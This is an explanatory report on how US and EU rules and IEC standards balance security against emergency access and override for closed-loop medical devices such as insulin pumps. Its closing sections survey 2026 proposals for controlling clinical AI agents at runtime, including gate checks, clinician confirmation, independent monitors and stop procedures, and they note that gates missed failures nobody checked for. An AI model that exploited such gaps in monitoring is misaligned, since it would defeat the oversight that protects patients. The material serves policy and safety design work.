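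Both rules require measures that keep treatment safe when communication is interrupted, lost or restored. The FDA rule for pumps gives the example of returning to a preprogrammed, safe delivery rate. The rule does not define a safe rate, so a pump could follow the example and still harm a patient whose preset basal rate is badly wrong.

Restoring communication can also create risks. Suppose a controller sends a command for 2 units of insulin just as the connection fails, and the wearer then gives 2 units manually. If the pump carries out the delayed command when the connection returns, the wearer gets 4 units. Manufacturers therefore have to test how the system handles commands, blocked tubes and device malfunctions during and after an outage.

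Pumps and controllers must also keep operating safely if they receive data outside the specified range. They must keep a record of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. Manufacturers must show in a study that intended users can operate the devices safely.

FDA's list of risks for pumps includes controller commands that conflict with commands already in the pump. Manufacturers must validate fail-safe features for such conflicts, but the rule does not specify which command should take priority. A pump might reject the later command, accept the smaller dose, or prompt the user to choose.

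The Omnipod 5 shows one way to meet the requirement on lost communication. According to a clearance summary reproduced by Innolitics, the system enters a limited automatic mode after 20 minutes without sensor data or while a new sensor warms up. In this mode, it delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin. It resumes full automatic control when it receives a valid glucose value. This return is quick, but it depends on the system correctly judging that the new value is valid.

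Both rules require authentication when devices connect to each other. The controller can normally take readings only from a cleared class of glucose sensor and send commands only to a cleared class of pump. These requirements allow different manufacturers' products to work together without the open access that let patients build their own systems with old Medtronic pumps.

Neither rule's design requirements include access for emergency staff whose equipment is not paired with the device. Staff may still be able to use the pump's own controls, because these pumps are also meant to work without a connected controller. But the rules do not guarantee that staff could stop automatic control or start a fallback mode.

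Tandem's original controller used a fixed algorithm, but the requirements on communication, records and testing should carry over well to a learned controller. For controllers, the FDA rule also requires clinical data from the intended patients and lets the agency require monitoring for rare harms after sale. This monitoring could help find patients a learned controller handles badly, though only after some of them had used it.

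### US guidance on cybersecurity and AI in 2026

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is the current final guidance on device security. Its recommendations are nonbinding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes.

The February 2026 version of FDA's premarket cybersecurity guidance mainly updated references to the agency's quality-management rules (Al-Faruque, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, 2026). FDA issued it through a procedure for minor changes and clarifications (DLA Piper, *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance*, 2026), so it is unlikely to change policy on emergency access.

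FDA's first premarket cybersecurity guidance, issued in 2014, advised manufacturers that security controls should not unreasonably hinder access to a device meant for emergencies. The word "unreasonably" left manufacturers to decide how much delay was acceptable. Later guidance has replaced that document.

Guidance on AI is less settled. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* is a January 2025 draft marked as not for implementation. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, FDA made finishing it a priority for the year ending in September 2027. The agency also plans draft guidance on generative AI and intends to finish its guidance on surgical robots. New documents may refer to AI as "Super Intelligence", the term FDA (2026) now uses under a presidential order.

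In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group. A system that could start an infusion by itself would rank high on both.

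Neither the draft nor the discussion paper gives manufacturers a binding duty to admit emergency staff or accept their commands.

### Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for systems it calls high-risk, including AI in medical devices that need third-party assessment before sale. EU device law puts closed-loop treatment systems in its highest risk class, so an insulin controller trained on data would qualify as high-risk. A pump that only follows rules written by people might not count as AI under the Act.

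Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The second half of that requirement is the difficult one for a medical device. On a ventilator, the button would have to end automatic adjustment but leave the machine running at fixed settings. The article doesn't identify the safe state for each treatment, so the manufacturer has to.

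Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Manufacturers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, or by other means. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to change how they work.

A manufacturer could satisfy both articles and still face a conflict between them. The device may not recognize an emergency doctor who presses the stop button, just as it would not recognize an attacker. Article 14 protects the people assigned to oversee the system, which does not include a passing doctor. Neither article gives the doctor's access priority over protection from intruders.

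Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the duties in Articles 14 and 15 would apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December it proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act's first annex, where the two articles would not apply to them directly. Device law could then add similar duties later. Because these proposals affect both the date and the scope, a manufacturer should rely on the current amended Act rather than the 2027 date.

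### What industrial security standards protect

Factories and power plants had to deal with locked-out operators before many medical devices had network connections. IEC 62443-4-2, a security standard for industrial control system components, requires those components to support essential functions, meaning those needed to protect health, safety and the environment and to keep the controlled equipment available.

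The standard takes its detailed constraints from a companion standard, IEC 62443-3-3. Security measures must not harm the essential functions of a system that has to stay available, unless a risk assessment supports doing so. An account used for essential functions must not be locked out, even temporarily. Identity checks must not prevent a safety function from starting, and recording who did what must not noticeably slow the system's response.

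In a hospital, these constraints would rule out some common security settings. A 15-minute lockout after failed logins would violate them if a nurse needed the account to keep an infusion running. The hospital could still lock the account used to install software, because nobody needs that account to keep a patient alive.

IEC TR 60601-4-5, published in 2021, adapts the industrial requirements to medical devices. It links essential functions to two established concepts in medical engineering, basic safety (freedom from unacceptable physical hazards) and essential performance (clinical functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk). As a technical report, it offers guidance, not binding requirements.

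The protection depends on which functions the manufacturer lists as essential. If the list includes only "continue basal insulin", the pump can keep delivering basal insulin while rejecting every command from the bedside. Adding "let anyone present end automatic control" would protect an override as well. The same list would work for a learned controller.

A broad list of essential functions also creates risk. If the list included changing a dose to any value, an intruder could do so as freely as a nurse. For an insulin pump, switching to the preset basal rate is a safer function to include.

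### When safety and security conflict

Suppose an unconscious patient arrives at a hospital with an insulin system that is still running automatically. The nurse has no password or paired equipment and wants to switch the pump to its preset basal rate. The table compares how much each text would help the nurse.

| Text | Status | Which yields? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's closed-loop guidance | Voluntary | Barriers to safe takeover should yield, but only once the device is in fallback | Manufacturer, with FDA reviewing the design |
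| US special controls for insulin systems | Binding | No order of priority; devices need both secure pairing and safe treatment | Manufacturer, with FDA judging whether the measures are appropriate |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Binding once they apply | No order of priority; assigned overseers must be able to stop the system | Manufacturer, with an outside body assessing the device |
| IEC 62443-4-2 | Voluntary | Access controls yield to essential functions, unless a risk assessment supports an exception | Whoever defines the essential functions and assesses the risk |
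| IEC TR 60601-4-5 | Voluntary | Access controls yield to essential functions | Manufacturer |

Only the industrial standard and its medical adaptation give a general order of priority. They would help the nurse if the manufacturer had listed the switch to basal delivery as essential. The FDA's recommendation on takeover would help if the system had already detected a fault, but it may not have.

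In every case, people make the decision long before the emergency, and a manufacturer may give too much weight to the harms that others could blame it for. A regulator could correct for this by asking each manufacturer to list the commands that no security measure may block and to explain each command it left out.

None of the texts requires manufacturers to measure how often security delays treatment. A well-argued risk assessment can therefore meet the requirements even if its estimates of both dangers are guesses.

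### Proposed runtime rules for clinical AI agents

An AI agent is software, often built on a large language model, that carries out a task in a series of steps, using tools. In 2026, several researchers proposed rules for controlling agents while they work. These rules are not standards or legal requirements, and they mostly concern agents that draft orders or make diagnoses. None has been tried on a device that adjusts treatment continuously.

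The most precise is the "runtime assurance contract" that Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes. Before an agent takes an important action, it must pass a series of checks, called gates. Each gate returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail, or "unknown". The agent may act only if

g₁ = g₂ = … = gₙ = 1

A failed or unknown result blocks the action, however good the other results are. In Zabolotnii's example, an agent prepares a medication order from an outdated drug list. The system must first refresh the list, then send the order to a qualified clinician. If no clinician can review it in time, the system must defer or stop, and must never approve the order automatically.

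The alternative is to add up risk signals and block the action when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose an out-of-date drug list adds 0.5 to the risk score, a missing source adds 0.3, an unsuitable software component adds 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. An order based on an out-of-date list would go ahead if nothing else were wrong. With a threshold of 0.2, any one of these failures would block the order, and the two methods would agree.

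Zabolotnii compared a scoring method with strict gates on artificial cases of a coding agent changing files. With its published example settings, the scoring method allowed 56 of 63 actions that it should have blocked. After tuning on the same cases, it matched the gates exactly. Strict gates prevent a good score from hiding a known failure, but on a further set of cases written by another company's AI model, they allowed 35 of 79 planted failures because no gate checked for those problems.

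Blocking is a reasonable default for a new medication order that can wait. If the same rule governed a norepinephrine pump, an unknown blood-pressure reading would block the next dose change. Zabolotnii's "defer" option would then hold a safe state, but someone else would have to define that state because the contract does not.

Approvals could also expire too quickly. Under the contract, a clinician's approval lapses if the information behind it changes before the agent acts. This protects a patient whose new blood test makes the approved action unsafe. But in intensive care, where readings change every few seconds, a clinician might have to approve the same action repeatedly unless the rule ignored small changes.

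*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer of software between clinical AI tools and patient care. It would block invalid data and uses outside a tool's approved purpose, and require a clinician to confirm high-risk decisions. The clinician could also change or reject a proposed treatment plan. Every override would be logged, and repeated overrides could lead the hospital to restrict, suspend or retest the tool.

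That last feature uses disagreement as evidence about the software, whereas alert systems often count it as a failure by staff. The feature would need to be used carefully, because clinicians override some good advice out of habit. Xu and colleagues describe the design using nine osteoporosis tools but have not built and tested the whole system. They propose running it silently before it affects care.

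*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a general stop procedure for AI agents. An independent monitor checks each action, a gate blocks those outside the agent's permissions, and a separate controller takes the system to a restricted or alternative safe state. A named person must authorise recovery. In a medical device, this requirement would have the same drawback as a latched state, since even a brief sensor dropout would leave the patient on fallback until that person responded. Ahn reports no working version or test results.

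Other proposals focus on patients. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) propose making human override a structural requirement for AI systems that make diagnoses in sub-Saharan Africa. One of their examples is software in Tanzania that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Health services use it because there are too few specialists to read the images, and patients have no formal way to ask for a human check. A right to override would help these patients only if the health service also provided someone qualified to overrule the software.
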